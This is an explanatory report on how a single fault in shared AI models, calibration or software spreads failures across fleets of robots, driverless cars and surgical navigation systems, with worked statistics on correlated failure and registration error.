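# Error propagation when one AI system controls a fleet of physical devices

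## Fleets, shared models and calibration

A fleet is a set of machines that run the same software or answer to the same controller. Driverless taxis, delivery drones, warehouse robots and hospital devices can make up fleets. Much of the appeal is economic, because engineers can improve every machine by improving the software once, but mistakes spread the same way. A shared fault is one defect in a model, setting, data file or service that many machines use. It may have no effect for months until a trigger (an outside condition, such as a flooded road) turns it into a failure. If many machines meet the trigger on the same day, many will fail that day.

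Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if machines failed independently. Often this is because of a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several machines, or a machine and its backup, fail. But one machine's failure can also stop others that have nothing wrong with them, as when a robot stalls in a warehouse aisle and holds up twenty others behind it.

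In this field, a model is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A shared fault can also come from an ordinary program or a single wrong number in a settings file, and it can do the same damage.

### Three ways to run many machines

In the simplest arrangement, each machine runs its own copy of one model and makes its own decisions. Driverless taxis work roughly this way. Waymo, for example, runs thousands of cars on one driving system. The cars can make the same mistake without communicating, because copies of a model give much the same output when they receive the same input. They usually fail at different times because they are on different streets and receive different inputs. A flaw in how the model handles standing water may affect one car this week and another next month, but a storm can expose all the cars to standing water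 at once and cause many of them to fail together.

Under central direction, by contrast, one system assigns work or routes to many machines, and each machine mostly carries out what it receives. Amazon's warehouses are a current example. By mid-2025 the company had deployed its one millionth robot, in a network of more than 300 facilities, according to Chain Store Age's *Amazon hits major robot milestone; launches new robotics AI model*. It announced a model called DeepFleet at the same time. Scott Dresser, the head of Amazon Robotics, compared the model to a traffic management system for a congested city (Digital Commerce 360, 2025), and Amazon said it would improve the fleet's travel times by 10% (The Robot Report).

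*DeepFleet* (Agaskar, Siva and colleagues, 2025) presents four models that predict what warehouse robots will do next from what they have just done. The paper describes a warehouse floor as a graph, a set of locations with permitted moves between them. A central coordinator issues tasks, such as moving a shelf from one location to another, and at each step a robot can move forward, rotate, load or unload, or wait. The most accurate model uses only data from each robot's neighbourhood, including its 30 nearest robots, and was trained on about 5 million robot-hours of warehouse data. The team tested the models' 60-second forecasts on seven days of data from seven floors that they had kept out of training. The most accurate model's estimate of the share of time robots lose to congestion was off by 3.4%, while the estimate from a model that treated the floor as an image was off by 187%.

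The models that Agaskar and colleagues evaluated forecast traffic, and in August 2025 the team was still developing uses such as rerouting robots around expected jams. Amazon's publicity, however, describes DeepFleet as already coordinating the robots. The floors have central direction with or without a learned model in charge. Each floor has to coordinate its own fleet, so no single planner directs all million robots. A bad plan would probably affect only one building, whereas a flaw in a model that Amazon used on every floor would extend beyond one building.

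In a swarm, robots coordinate by sensing or messaging one another. A swarm can also have a central controller, but the distinctive kind has none, and the group's behaviour emerges from each member following the same local rules. In a well-known 2014 laboratory demonstration, Michael Rubenstein and colleagues at Harvard got 1,024 coin-sized robots, called Kilobots, to assemble themselves into shapes such as a star. Each robot edged around the outside of the group, estimated its position from its neighbours' signals, and stopped once it was inside the target shape. All the robots ran the same program, so errors in a swarm can come from a fault in the shared software as well as from bad information passed between members.

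Real fleets mix these arrangements. Amazon's Proteus robot, which works among people, uses foundation models (large models that engineers adapt to many tasks) for vision and decisions, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. DeepFleet is meant for the company's simpler drive units. A driverless taxi makes its driving decisions on board but may depend on remote assistance from people who answer its requests for help.

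### How far surgery is from a fleet under one AI

Surgery is a long way from having one AI control many surgical robots. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) identifies 49 surgical robots in US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records from 2015 to 2023. Of these, 42 worked under the surgeon's continuous control. Four could carry out preprogrammed actions for a specific task, and the three most autonomous could also generate a plan for the individual patient. Only two had machine-learning features in their FDA submissions, which helped with tasks such as steering the camera and taking measurements.

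Surgeons control the da Vinci, the most familiar surgical robot, remotely from a console, and its arms reproduce their movements. They used it in about 3.15 million procedures in 2025.

Some machines already cut tissue without a hand guiding them. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, give the example of laser eye surgery, where the surgeon sets the parameters and positions the eye, and the lasers then cut and reshape the cornea on their own. Orthopaedic robots mill bone to a plan that the surgeon has approved. Gumbs and colleagues put bone milling at level 4 of their autonomy scale, while Lee and colleagues rate a bone-milling robot at level 3 of theirs, so the level numbers are less exact than they look. The autonomy in these cases is programmed rather than learned, which makes the machine's behaviour easier to predict, but an error in the program can still appear in every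 clinic that uses it.

Learned autonomy is still experimental. The best-known result is the Surgical Robot Transformer-Hierarchy (SRT-H), which Kim, Chen and colleagues tested on pig gallbladders outside the body (*SRT-H*, 2025). A high-level model monitors the operation and issues instructions in plain language, which a low-level model turns into robot movements. The high-level model produces both a task instruction and a correction, such as moving the left gripper closer, along with a flag that determines which of the two the low-level model receives. To make corrections possible, the researchers put the robot into bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and recorded how to recover. They collected about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders, according to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025).

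The robot then completed the clipping and cutting steps of a gallbladder removal on all eight gallbladders tested, without human intervention. None of the eight had been used in training. In one recorded case, the robot moved to clip both tubes at once, and the high-level model redirected the clip applier to a single tube.

Eight out of eight is impressive for a task this long, but it is a small sample. A robot that failed 30% of the time would still succeed eight times in a row about 6% of the time. A long task is also harder to complete because every step has to work. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset covering the same phase of the operation, divides it into 17 tasks. If each task succeeded 99% of the time, independently and with no chance to recover, the whole sequence would succeed only about 84% of the time. The recovery behaviour may therefore be the more important part of the result.

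The main advance in 2026 was the move from dead tissue to living animals. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, clipped sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments, recorded 849 usable demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits, and trained a model on them. The model then controlled two robot arms, with a live electrosurgical cutter, on four other rabbits. It completed the operation in three. In the fourth, a safety limit on the arm's joints halted the robot before the model could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four survived the week of observation.

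Yee and colleagues rightly do not claim full autonomy. The surgeon placed the instruments, pressed a key to tell the model which phase the operation was in, and could take back control at any moment. The keypress was necessary because the software meant to recognise the phase agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time with the endoscope (the camera inside the body) used that day. The model was in control for about 15 to 34 seconds per animal.

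Other work from 2026 is further from autonomous surgery than its headlines might suggest. The *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) covers two gallbladder removals on live pigs, but surgeons operated the humanoids, as Cockerill (2026) reports in *World First*. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* covers entire soft-tissue operations on living subjects, but the software controlled only the surgeon's view.

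None of these experiments had one model operating on several patients at once. For now, the fleet risk in surgery comes mostly from what the assisting machines have in common. A navigation system such as TruDi shows a surgeon where an instrument is inside the patient's head but doesn't move the instrument. An error in its display can lead the surgeon to move the instrument to the wrong place.

### Two meanings of calibration

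Measurement calibration means setting an instrument so that its readings match true positions, doses or quantities. A bathroom scale that shows 2 kg when empty will add 2 kg to everyone who steps on it until someone resets the zero. Many sensors have this kind of error (an offset) together with a gain error, which stretches or shrinks every reading by the same proportion:

reading = gain × true value + offset

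In the rabbit experiment, one of the sensors on the surgeon's instruments measured how deep the tip had gone into the body. Its typical error was 5.6 mm before Yee and colleagues corrected for a fixed gain and offset, and 1.36 mm afterward.

Timing also needs calibrating. In an early version of the device, the depth readings lagged about a third of a second behind the readings of the instrument's angle. The team trained one model on the uncorrected recordings and another on corrected ones, then tested each in 16 simulated operations. The model trained on corrected recordings lifted the tissue in 81% of its operations, and the other model did so in 19%. Yet the worse model scored slightly better on the standard offline test, which compares a model's predicted movements with recorded ones. Anyone relying on that test would have chosen the worse model, and if it had been deployed to a hundred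 robots, they would all have had the same problem.

Confidence calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose that on 1,000 occasions a model reports 95% confidence that the path ahead is clear. The model is well calibrated if the path is clear on about 950 of them, and overconfident if it is clear on only 800. In symbols, good calibration means P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p for every p.

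Calibration matters most where a machine's behaviour depends on a confidence threshold. If a robot stops and requests help whenever its confidence drops below 90%, overconfidence keeps it from asking when it needs help, and every robot with that model fails to ask in the same situations. Calibration matters less where the software only ranks confidences. When two robots claim the same spot in one of DeepFleet's simulated forecasts, the software accepts the claim with the higher confidence, so overstating every probability by the same amount would not change the choice. Good calibration on average can also hide bad calibration in particular conditions, such as heavy rain at night, if those conditions are rare in the test data.

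### Systematic and random error

A systematic error goes in the same direction every time, as with a scale that always adds 2 kg. A random error varies from one use to the next and tends to average out. If a sensor has a constant offset b and random noise with standard deviation σ, the average of n independent readings still contains all of b, while the noise in the average shrinks to σ/√n. If b and σ are both 2 mm, averaging 100 readings reduces the noise to 0.2 mm, but the offset stays at 2 mm, so people become more confident in a value that is still wrong.

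An error can be systematic for one robot but close to random across the fleet. A knock that bends one robot's camera mount makes that robot misjudge every distance in the same way, but such knocks happen to different robots at different times and bend the mounts in different directions. A wrong camera setting that the manufacturer loads onto every robot is systematic both for each robot and across the fleet. It is also harder to notice, because comparing robots with each other, a natural way to find a faulty unit, shows no difference between them.

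### Four routes from one error to many machines

The first way an error can spread across a fleet is through shared calibration. Many machines use the same wrong reference value, correction table or setup procedure, and each then works as designed but with false numbers. The error can also enter earlier, as in the timing example, where the fault was in the recordings used to train the model.

A shared release is a version of software or a model that the operator sends to machines in use. One flawed release can put the same defect on every machine within hours or days, depending on how fast the operator distributes it. The operator can often undo it with a rollback, which returns the machines to an earlier version, if they can still receive it.

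A fleet can fail even when nothing is wrong with its machines, because they depend on a shared service such as a central planner, a map server, a mobile network or a remote assistance centre. If that service stops responding, each machine has to fall back on its minimal risk condition, the state it is designed to enter when it cannot safely continue, such as being parked at the roadside. This is sensible for one car but can cause problems when several hundred do it on the same evening. A service that keeps responding but gives wrong answers can be worse, because nothing prompts the machines to stop.

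The last of the four routes is messages between machines, and it is the only one in which an error spreads from one machine to another. If one robot reports a false position, its neighbours adjust to it and pass the error on in their own reports. The error may shrink as correct readings from other robots dilute it, or grow if each robot treats its neighbours' agreement as new evidence.

The routes can combine. A wrong calibration table is often part of a release, and a central planner can pass one robot's false report to every other robot on the floor.

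## Why a shared fault makes rare disasters larger

A shared fault can bunch a fleet's failures together without changing their long-run average, so that a long period with few or no failures ends in a day with many. A hypothetical fleet of 4,000 machines, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day, shows how much difference this makes.

If the machines fail independently, the fleet averages 4 failures a day, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 2. Roughly four days in five have between 2 and 6 failures, and 15 or more happen in a day less than once a century. An operator with enough crews to recover 20 machines a day would almost never run short of crews.

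If all 4,000 machines fail together on 1 day in 1,000 and never fail otherwise, the average is still 4 failures a day, but the standard deviation is about 126. The same crews would need 200 days to clear up after the bad day. The chance of at least one such day in a year is about 31%.

Whether failing together is worse than failing separately depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If each failure does the same harm regardless of the others, both do equal harm in the long run. That is plausible for delivery robots that drop parcels, but much less so for hospital machines, because patients can go to another hospital only if the machines there still work. If harm grew with the square of the number of failures in a day (an arbitrary choice), failing together would do about 800 times as much harm on average.

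### How a small correlation adds up

Most real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. The pairwise correlation r measures how strongly the failures of two machines go together. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail on the same days. For N machines that each fail with probability p, all with the same correlation r, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the daily number of failures is:

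variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The part before the bracket is the variance for independent machines. The bracket accounts for the correlation between every pair of machines, and 4,000 machines make about 8 million pairs. With r = 0.01, the bracket equals 1 + 3,999 × 0.01, or about 41. The variance is therefore about 41 times as large as it would be for independent machines, and the standard deviation rises from 2 to about 13.

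Nobody would notice a correlation this small by watching two machines. Both would fail on the same day about once in 250 years, compared with once in 2,700 years if their failures were independent.

Even a precise value of r does not determine how bad the worst day will be. An r of 0.01 could mean that about 44 machines fail on one day in 11 and none on the other days. It could also mean that about 4 machines fail independently each day, and all 4,000 fail on the same day about once every 270 years.

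Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, show the same problem in smaller systems. They compared six models of simultaneous failure, all set to have the same dependence between any two components. Among 30 strongly dependent components, the average number that failed at the first breakdown ranged from about 2 to 15, depending on the model. An operator who knows only how pairs of machines behave therefore can't work out how many recovery crews to keep.

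### The beta factor

Engineers in nuclear power and in process industries such as chemicals have worked on this problem for decades, because their safety systems rely on backups that must not fail together. In 1975 K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model, which is perhaps still the most common approach, according to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. It divides the failure rate λ of each unit into an independent part and a shared part, and β is the shared fraction:

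λ = λ(independent) + λ(shared), with β = λ(shared) / λ

If β is 10% in the invented fleet, each machine has a 9 in 10,000 chance of failing by itself on a given day, and the whole fleet has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing together. The chance of a fleet-wide failure within a year is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^365, or about 3.6%. The average stays at about 4 failures a day, but the standard deviation is about 40.

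The operator therefore also has about a 96% chance of getting through a year without a fleet-wide failure. The records for that year would look like those of a fleet whose devices fail independently at a slightly lower rate. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that analysts usually know a lot about a component's total failure rate and very little about common-cause failures.

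With so little data, engineers often estimate β from a checklist. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, includes one with 37 questions on matters such as physical separation, variety of design and staff training. The answers give a β of 0.5% to 5% for the units that process signals, and 1% to 10% for sensors and for devices such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen note that critics have found some questions ambiguous and the scores rather arbitrary. According to Lagos and Ávila, the beta factor is still the default in such standards.

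Even a modest β greatly reduces the value of a backup. Suppose a plant has two identical pressure sensors, either of which can shut it down, and staff test them at intervals of τ. If λ is the rate of failures that stay hidden until a test, the average probability that neither sensor works when needed is approximately:

[(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2

The left-hand term covers separate failures of both sensors, and the right-hand term covers shared ones. With λτ = 0.01 and β = 10%, the terms are 0.000027 and 0.0005, so shared failures make up about 95% of the risk. Adding the second sensor makes the plant about 9 times safer, compared with 150 times if the sensors were fully independent. A third identical sensor would not change the shared term.

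The checklist values don't transfer directly to a fleet of robots or cars. They describe equipment whose designers often tried to keep the units separate, whereas a fleet operator deliberately puts the same software on every machine. But in the beta-factor model, every shared failure hits all the units, which is too pessimistic for machines scattered over several cities. The 3.6% is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for any real fleet.

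### A fault needs a trigger

Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor, the common property that exposes several units to that cause. Coupling factors include shared software, maintenance staff and location. Machines that run the same model always share software, so how many fail together depends largely on whether they also encounter the trigger at the same time.

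If the fleet in the earlier example has 4,000 cars that handle standing water badly, and each car meets a deep puddle on 1 day in 1,000, independently of the others, the fleet averages about 4 failures a day with a standard deviation of 2. These failures are statistically independent even though they all come from the same flaw. If the water instead comes from a flood that covers every street on 1 day in 1,000, all the cars fail together and the standard deviation is 126.

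A more realistic storm would catch only some of the cars. Say that storms come on 1 day in 100 and raise each car's chance of failing that day to 5%, while on other days the chance is about 0.05%. The fleet then has about 2 failures on an ordinary day and 200 on a stormy one, which still averages 4. If the cars fail independently once the weather is given, the correlation depends only on how much the daily probability of failure varies:

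r = variance of the daily failure probability / [p(1 − p)]

For these storms, r is about 0.024. The table compares four versions of the fleet, all with the same average.

| How the machines fail | Standard deviation | Bad days |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2 | 13 or more failures about once in 10 years |
| More often in storms | 20 | About 200 failures on 1 day in 100 |
| 10% of failures shared by the whole fleet | 40 | All 4,000 about once in 27 years |
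| Always together | 126 | All 4,000 about once in 3 years |

Weather, road closures and power cuts are the obvious shared triggers. Dates can be shared triggers too, since a program that mishandles a particular date will fail everywhere when that date arrives. Distance protects cars in one city from a storm in another, but it doesn't protect them from a date-related fault.

Some triggers also build up slowly. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish sudden shocks from stresses such as heat or humidity, which make units fail over a period. A heatwave that wears out batteries over a week gives the operator a few days to react.

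If the cars meet puddles one at a time, the operator also gets a warning, probably within the first day. If finding and fixing the flaw takes 10 days, about 40 cars will have failed by then. In the citywide flood, all 4,000 fail before anyone can learn from the first failures. A long record without failures is therefore weak evidence that a fleet can cope with a condition it has rarely met.

### What sharing a model gains

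Sharing a model also has large benefits, because one repair can reach every machine and the model can learn from the mistakes of all of them. If sharing lowers the failure rate enough, it can be worth the risk of a larger disaster.

Suppose that separate models would give the invented fleet its 1 in 1,000 failure rate with no shared failures. A single shared model would halve the rate, but 10% of the remaining failures would come from the whole fleet failing at once. Separate models would produce about 1,460 failures a year. The shared model would produce about 657 isolated failures a year, plus a 1.8% chance each year that all 4,000 machines fail on the same day. On average, sharing does less harm unless each failure in a fleet-wide event is more than 11 times as harmful as an isolated one. Sharing therefore looks like an easy choice for parcel robots, but a factor of 11 is plausible for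 machines that emergency services rely on.

There is now good evidence that learning across a fleet can reduce failures. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes an experiment from October 2026 in which up to 96 two-armed robots shared models for five tasks, such as folding a T-shirt and packing a phone into its box. People first trained the models with demonstrations and corrections, then only reset the scene and recorded whether each attempt succeeded. When a robot failed, the software searched the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments and gave them extra weight in training.

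The researchers then tested the models on two robots that had contributed no training data. Success rates on the five tasks ranged from 93.3% to 99.2%, with 120 trials per task. Learning with 96 robots raised the success rate for packing phones from 79.2% to 98.3%, cutting failures by 92%.

Smaller fleets did less well. With 16 robots, success at packing phones reached only 86.7%, and with 8 robots, training lowered it from 79.2% to 70.8%. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so the larger fleets also had more data, and the experiment can't separate the effect of fleet size from the effect of more data. But the result with 8 robots shows that learning from a fleet can make the shared model worse. If an operator deployed such an update without noticing the drop, every robot would become less reliable.

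*Learning from Fleet Experience* also reports 30 incidents on 22 robots during a working day with all 96 robots, ranging from network interruptions to faulty joints. If incidents that began within two minutes of each other are counted as one event, there were 19 events, or one every 22 minutes. The fleet lost only 1.3% of its 660 robot-hours to them, because the system could restart an affected robot while the others kept working. When the researchers replayed the day's records as if each event had stopped the whole fleet for 10 minutes, the robots completed 26% fewer attempts.

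These numbers show that a fleet can keep working through the failures of individual robots. They do not cover a fault in the shared model. Restarting a robot would not remove such a fault, because the robot would still be running the same model. All 96 robots also received their movements from cloud servers over a single dedicated link, and the team left failures of the servers and the link out of its calculations. A small correlated failure occurred when a host computer ran out of memory and four robots stopped within two minutes of each other. None of the four returned to operation that day.

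The robots shared a model but were not equally reliable. Two succeeded in most of their attempts, and two others in fewer than half. Differences between the robots or their workstations evidently mattered a great deal, which is what we would expect if a failure needs a trigger as well as a fault.

### The argument against algorithmic monoculture

Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have debated a similar trade-off in algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop if every field holds the same variety. The concern is that a shared algorithm may do well in normal conditions but fail everywhere when conditions change.

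Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, argue that sharing an algorithm can do harm even in normal conditions. In their model, two firms choose in random order and hire one candidate each. Each firm can use its own imperfect ranking of the candidates or a more accurate ranking available to both. If both use the shared ranking, the firm that chooses second has to take the runner-up. If it used its own ranking, it would often get its first choice, who is better on average than the runner-up on an equally accurate ranking. Separate rankings keep this advantage even when the shared one is slightly more accurate. Each firm may then do better by using the shared ranking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither used it.

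This result depends on the firms competing for the same people, so it mostly doesn't apply to machines. A driverless car can make the best decision even if another car has already made the same one. If a shared model is more accurate on each street, it will lower the average failure rate. The result may apply where machines compete for something scarce, as when every car picks the same detour around a closed road. The older concern about unusual conditions, which is the problem of the shared trigger again, does apply to machines.

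Raghavan has since co-written a partial defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which points out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without work whether or not firms share an algorithm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it analyses. This offers little reassurance about machines, because their total number of failures isn't fixed, and one car getting stuck in floodwater doesn't keep another from getting stuck.

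Another part of Hedden and Raghavan's paper is more relevant to fleets that learn. They simulated people who repeatedly choose between two options and always pick the one with the better record so far. When everyone shared the same records, an early run of bad luck could turn them all away from the better option. Several groups with separate records were more likely to gather enough evidence to identify it. A fleet that trains on its own successes could have the same problem, because a technique the shared model has dropped produces no new successes to learn from. Besides separate learning, deliberately trying uncertain options also helps. In the paper's hiring simulations, however, firms that pooled all their initial information chose better candidates than firms that kept it separate.

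Two fleets can also share a fault without running the same model. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether models built from the same components tend to fail the same people. They divided the observed rate at which all the models fail a person by the rate expected if failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means no more joint failures than chance would produce. For two machines in the invented fleet with r = 0.01, the equivalent ratio is about 11.

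Sharing training data reliably raised the ratio in experiments by Bommasani and colleagues. Building on the same foundation model had mixed effects, depending on how the researchers adapted the model to each task. Commercial models from different companies also fail together more often than they would by chance, according to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023). A city with two competing robot fleets may therefore have less protection than it appears to, especially if both companies trained their models on much the same data.

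## How a calibration error reaches a surgical instrument

A single update can spread a fault in surgical navigation software to many hospitals, but the fault usually harms patients one at a time because the trigger is often something in a patient's anatomy or the choice of instrument. A surgeon who finds an instrument in the wrong place therefore has little reason to suspect that a surgeon at another hospital has just had the same problem.

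Surgical navigation works a little like satellite navigation in a car. The surgeon sees the patient's scan on a screen, with a mark showing where the tip of the instrument is. Placing the mark correctly takes several steps, and an error in any of them can affect one patient or every patient.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Error that stays with one patient | Error that repeats at every site |
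|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | The patient | A 3D image | The patient moves during the scan | Software reads the image at the wrong scale |
| Labelling by a model | The image | Outlines of arteries, nerves and bone | A blurred image misleads the model | The model mislabels one type of anatomy |
| Registration | Matching points on the image and the patient | The rotation and shift that line them up | A marker slips on the skin | The matching software has a bug |
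| Tracking | Signals from cameras or magnetic sensors | The instrument's position relative to the patient | Someone knocks the reference frame | The factory calibrates every tracker wrongly |
| Tip calibration | The tracked position and the instrument's stored shape | The position of the tip | The instrument is bent | The software stores the wrong shape |
| Display or robot motion | The tip position, the image and any plan | A mark on a screen, or a movement | Staff load the wrong patient's plan | Software draws the mark, or moves the arm, to the wrong place |

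Some errors affect only one hospital. If its scanner makes everything 1% too large, 100 mm appears as 101 mm for every patient scanned on it. The scan can also be out of date. According to *Image-to-Patient Registration in Computer-Assisted Surgery of Head and Neck* (Taleb, Guigou and colleagues, 2023), hospitals generally take it hours or days before the operation.

Labelling is the step most likely to involve a learned model, and many systems do without it. According to Acclarent, the company that sold it, the TruDi sinus surgery system has a model that identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks (Reuters, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, 2026). If such a model mislabelled an artery in patients who had already had sinus surgery, it would probably do so in every hospital that treated such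 patients.

A similar report to the FDA alleged that another product, Sonio Detect, which analyses prenatal ultrasound images, mislabelled fetal body parts. The report does not describe harm to any patient, and the product's owner, Samsung Medison, told Reuters that it does not indicate a safety issue.

Tracking software measures the instrument's position relative to a reference frame fixed to the patient, so the patient can move without spoiling the alignment. The tracker often follows a sensor or markers on the instrument's handle, and the software calculates the tip's position from a stored distance and direction. This step is easy to overlook because the handle's position can be correct while the tip's is wrong.

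When the error appears as a misplaced mark on a screen, the surgeon can compare the mark with what the endoscope shows. A robot can turn the same error directly into movement. Spine robots such as Mazor hold a drill guide at a planned position, and Mako, which surgeons use for joint replacement, keeps the saw inside a planned boundary. The da Vinci robot mostly avoids the problem because the surgeon steers by a live camera view.

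### Lining up the scan with the patient

For registration, a member of the surgical team typically touches several points on the patient with a tracked pointer. The points may be natural landmarks, such as the tip of the nose and the corners of the eyes, or markers (fiducials) that also appear in the scan. Taleb and colleagues conclude that markers screwed into the skull are still the standard for accuracy. Markers stuck to the skin are less invasive, but skin moves, which can add errors of a millimetre or more.

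The software now has N pairs of points, with xᵢ for each marker's position in the scan and yᵢ for its position on the patient. It looks for the rotation R and shift t that make the following sum as small as possible:

Σ |R xᵢ + t − yᵢ|²

*LARK* (2026), which presents a low-cost tracking system, uses a common method to align two sets of points. The software moves both sets so that their centres coincide, finds the best rotation with a matrix method called singular value decomposition, and then calculates the shift.

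Engineers distinguish three errors here. The fiducial localisation error (FLE) is the distance between a marker's measured and true positions. The fiducial registration error (FRE) is the typical gap that remains between matching markers after the software has lined them up. The target registration error (TRE) is the gap at the place where the surgeon is operating, so it is the one that matters to the patient. Engineers can measure the TRE directly only at points whose true position they already know.

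Fitzpatrick, West and Maurer (1998), in *Derivation of expected registration error for point-based rigid-body registration*, worked out how to predict it. Wang, Dona and colleagues (2021), in *Fiducial detection and registration for 3D IMRT QA with organ‐specific dose information*, give the formula as:

TRE²(r) ≈ (FLE²/N) × [1 + ⅓ (d₁²/f₁² + d₂²/f₂² + d₃²/f₃²)]

- r is the target point, and TRE²(r) is the expected squared error there.
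- FLE² is the expected squared error in locating one marker.
- N is the number of markers.
- d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the target's distances from three perpendicular axes through the centre of the markers.
- f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the markers' own typical (root-mean-square) distances from the same axes.

Suppose a surgeon uses four markers, each located to within about 1 mm, with typical distances of 50 mm from every axis. At the centre of the markers, the distances from the three axes (d₁, d₂ and d₃) are all zero, and the expected error is 1/√4 = 0.5 mm. At a target 100 mm from the centre along one axis, the distances are 0, 100 and 100 mm, and the error rises to about 0.96 mm. If the markers are bunched half as far apart, the error at the same target is about 1.7 mm. Spreading the markers widely and, if possible, around the target therefore reduces the error. This is difficult in sinus surgery, where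 the convenient landmarks are on the face and the dangerous structures are deep behind it.

The FRE does not reflect any of this. The root of its expected square, FLE² × (N − 2)/N, is about 0.7 mm in all three cases. Fitzpatrick and his co-authors also concluded that accuracy is generally worst near the markers that appear to match best, a result they called surprising. A marker far from the others has a strong influence on the fit and pulls it toward its own measured position, which includes measurement error.

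A low FRE can also result from removing points. *Multimodal Image-based Robotic Assistance and Guidance Environment (MIRAGE)* (2026) describes a system that lets the operator edit or remove points during registration. Removing the worst-matching point and fitting again can never raise the FRE. Removal is right if someone touched the wrong spot, but if the point was sound, the surgeon loses a marker and perhaps some of the spread between markers, so the error at the target may grow while the FRE falls.

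A better test measures the error at points that were not used in the fit. *SurgNavAR* (2026), a navigation framework for augmented-reality headsets, was tested this way on a printed model head with ten small hollows on its surface. Some of the hollows were used to register the head, and the error was measured at the others.

### A small rotation and a fixed offset

A rotation error does more damage the further the target is from the centre of rotation. For a small angle, the displacement is approximately:

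displacement = distance × angle in radians

A 1 degree rotational error in calibration moves a point 100 mm from the center of rotation by about 1.7 mm, and a point 20 mm from it by 0.35 mm. According to Taleb and colleagues, surgeons consider an error above 2 mm unacceptable when they steer an instrument to a target in the brain by coordinates, and the limit for cochlear implants is 0.5 mm. A 1 degree error is therefore close to the first limit at 100 mm and reaches the second at about 29 mm.

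A small error can cause such a rotation. If two markers are 57 mm apart and the surgeon touches 1 mm to the side of one, the line between them turns by 1 degree. That error affects only one operation, but a 1 degree error in an instrument's stored angle would repeat in every operation with that instrument.

A fixed offset is a systematic error, so averaging doesn't remove it. If the software places the tip of an instrument 2 mm from its true position every time, the average error is still 2 mm after 10,000 operations. Even errors that average out across operations can harm individual patients. Averaging can, however, help an investigator detect the offset. If other errors vary randomly by about 1 mm, the average of ten checks against a point of known position would be about 2 mm, plus or minus 0.3 mm, which is enough to expose the fault.

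The standard formula would not expose the calibration error. *Estimating FLEimage distributions of manual fiducial localization in CT images* explains that such formulas, in their simplest form, assume that errors in locating the markers average to zero. Researchers have extended them to cover bias. If a faulty pointer puts every marker 2 mm too far to the left, the software finds a shift 2 mm too far to the left. The markers match as well as before, so the fiducial registration error (FRE) stays the same, but the screen shows a correctly calibrated instrument 2 mm from its true position. Checking the alignment with the faulty pointer may not reveal the problem, because the pointer's error can cancel out if the surgeon holds it at the same angle as when locating the markers.

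Showing the uncertainty on the screen has the same weakness. *Visual display for surgical targeting* describes a display that draws ellipses around the instrument tip and the target, based on a predicted 95% region for the error. This is a sensible way to warn a surgeon about random error, but with an unknown offset, the software would draw an ellipse of the usual size around the wrong point.

Fixed errors add up faster than random ones. If five steps each contribute an independent random error of 0.5 mm, the total is typically √5 × 0.5, or about 1.1 mm. Five fixed errors of 0.5 mm in the same direction add up to 2.5 mm. *Extension of target registration error theory to the composition of transforms* (2002) extends the prediction of random error to a tracked probe and a reference frame on the patient, so engineers can estimate it for more of the chain, but they still have to measure the fixed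 error.

In a 2017 warning, published by the American Society of Anesthesiologists as *Frameless Stereotaxic Navigation Systems*, the FDA recommended that surgeons place the instrument's tip on a recognisable landmark, compare its actual position with the one on the screen, and repeat the check throughout the operation. This can catch a fixed offset because the landmark is independent of the software. It is less reliable for detecting a rotational error, which may be too small to see at a landmark on the face but large enough to matter at the base of the skull.

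### One confidence threshold on every console

Miscalibrated confidence can also spread through a fleet. Suppose 200 hospitals each use the same navigation system for five operations a week. In every operation, the system's model outlines an important artery and reports 95% confidence, but it is right only 80% of the time. Every console prompts the surgeon to check the outline if confidence falls below 90%.

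If the stated 95% confidence were accurate, about 50 of the 1,000 outlines each week would be wrong. In fact about 200 are, and no console prompts a check, because 95% is above the threshold at every hospital.

A well-calibrated model with the same accuracy would report 80% confidence, and every console would prompt the surgeon to check the outline. This would be tedious, since surgeons would review 800 correct outlines each week to find 200 wrong ones. But if they caught nine in ten of the errors, only about 20 a week would get through. The manufacturer might not need to retrain the model, since lowering the reported confidence from 95% to 80% would be enough to trigger the checks.

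Using the same threshold everywhere also removes a chance to discover the fault. If a few hospitals had set theirs at 97%, their surgeons would have checked every outline and noticed within weeks that far too many were wrong.

A single hospital could find the problem from its own results. Over four weeks, it would expect one wrong outline in 20 but get about four. That would happen less than 2% of the time if the system's 95% confidence were accurate. But the hospital would have to record whether each outline was right, and a surgeon who works around a bad outline may not report it.

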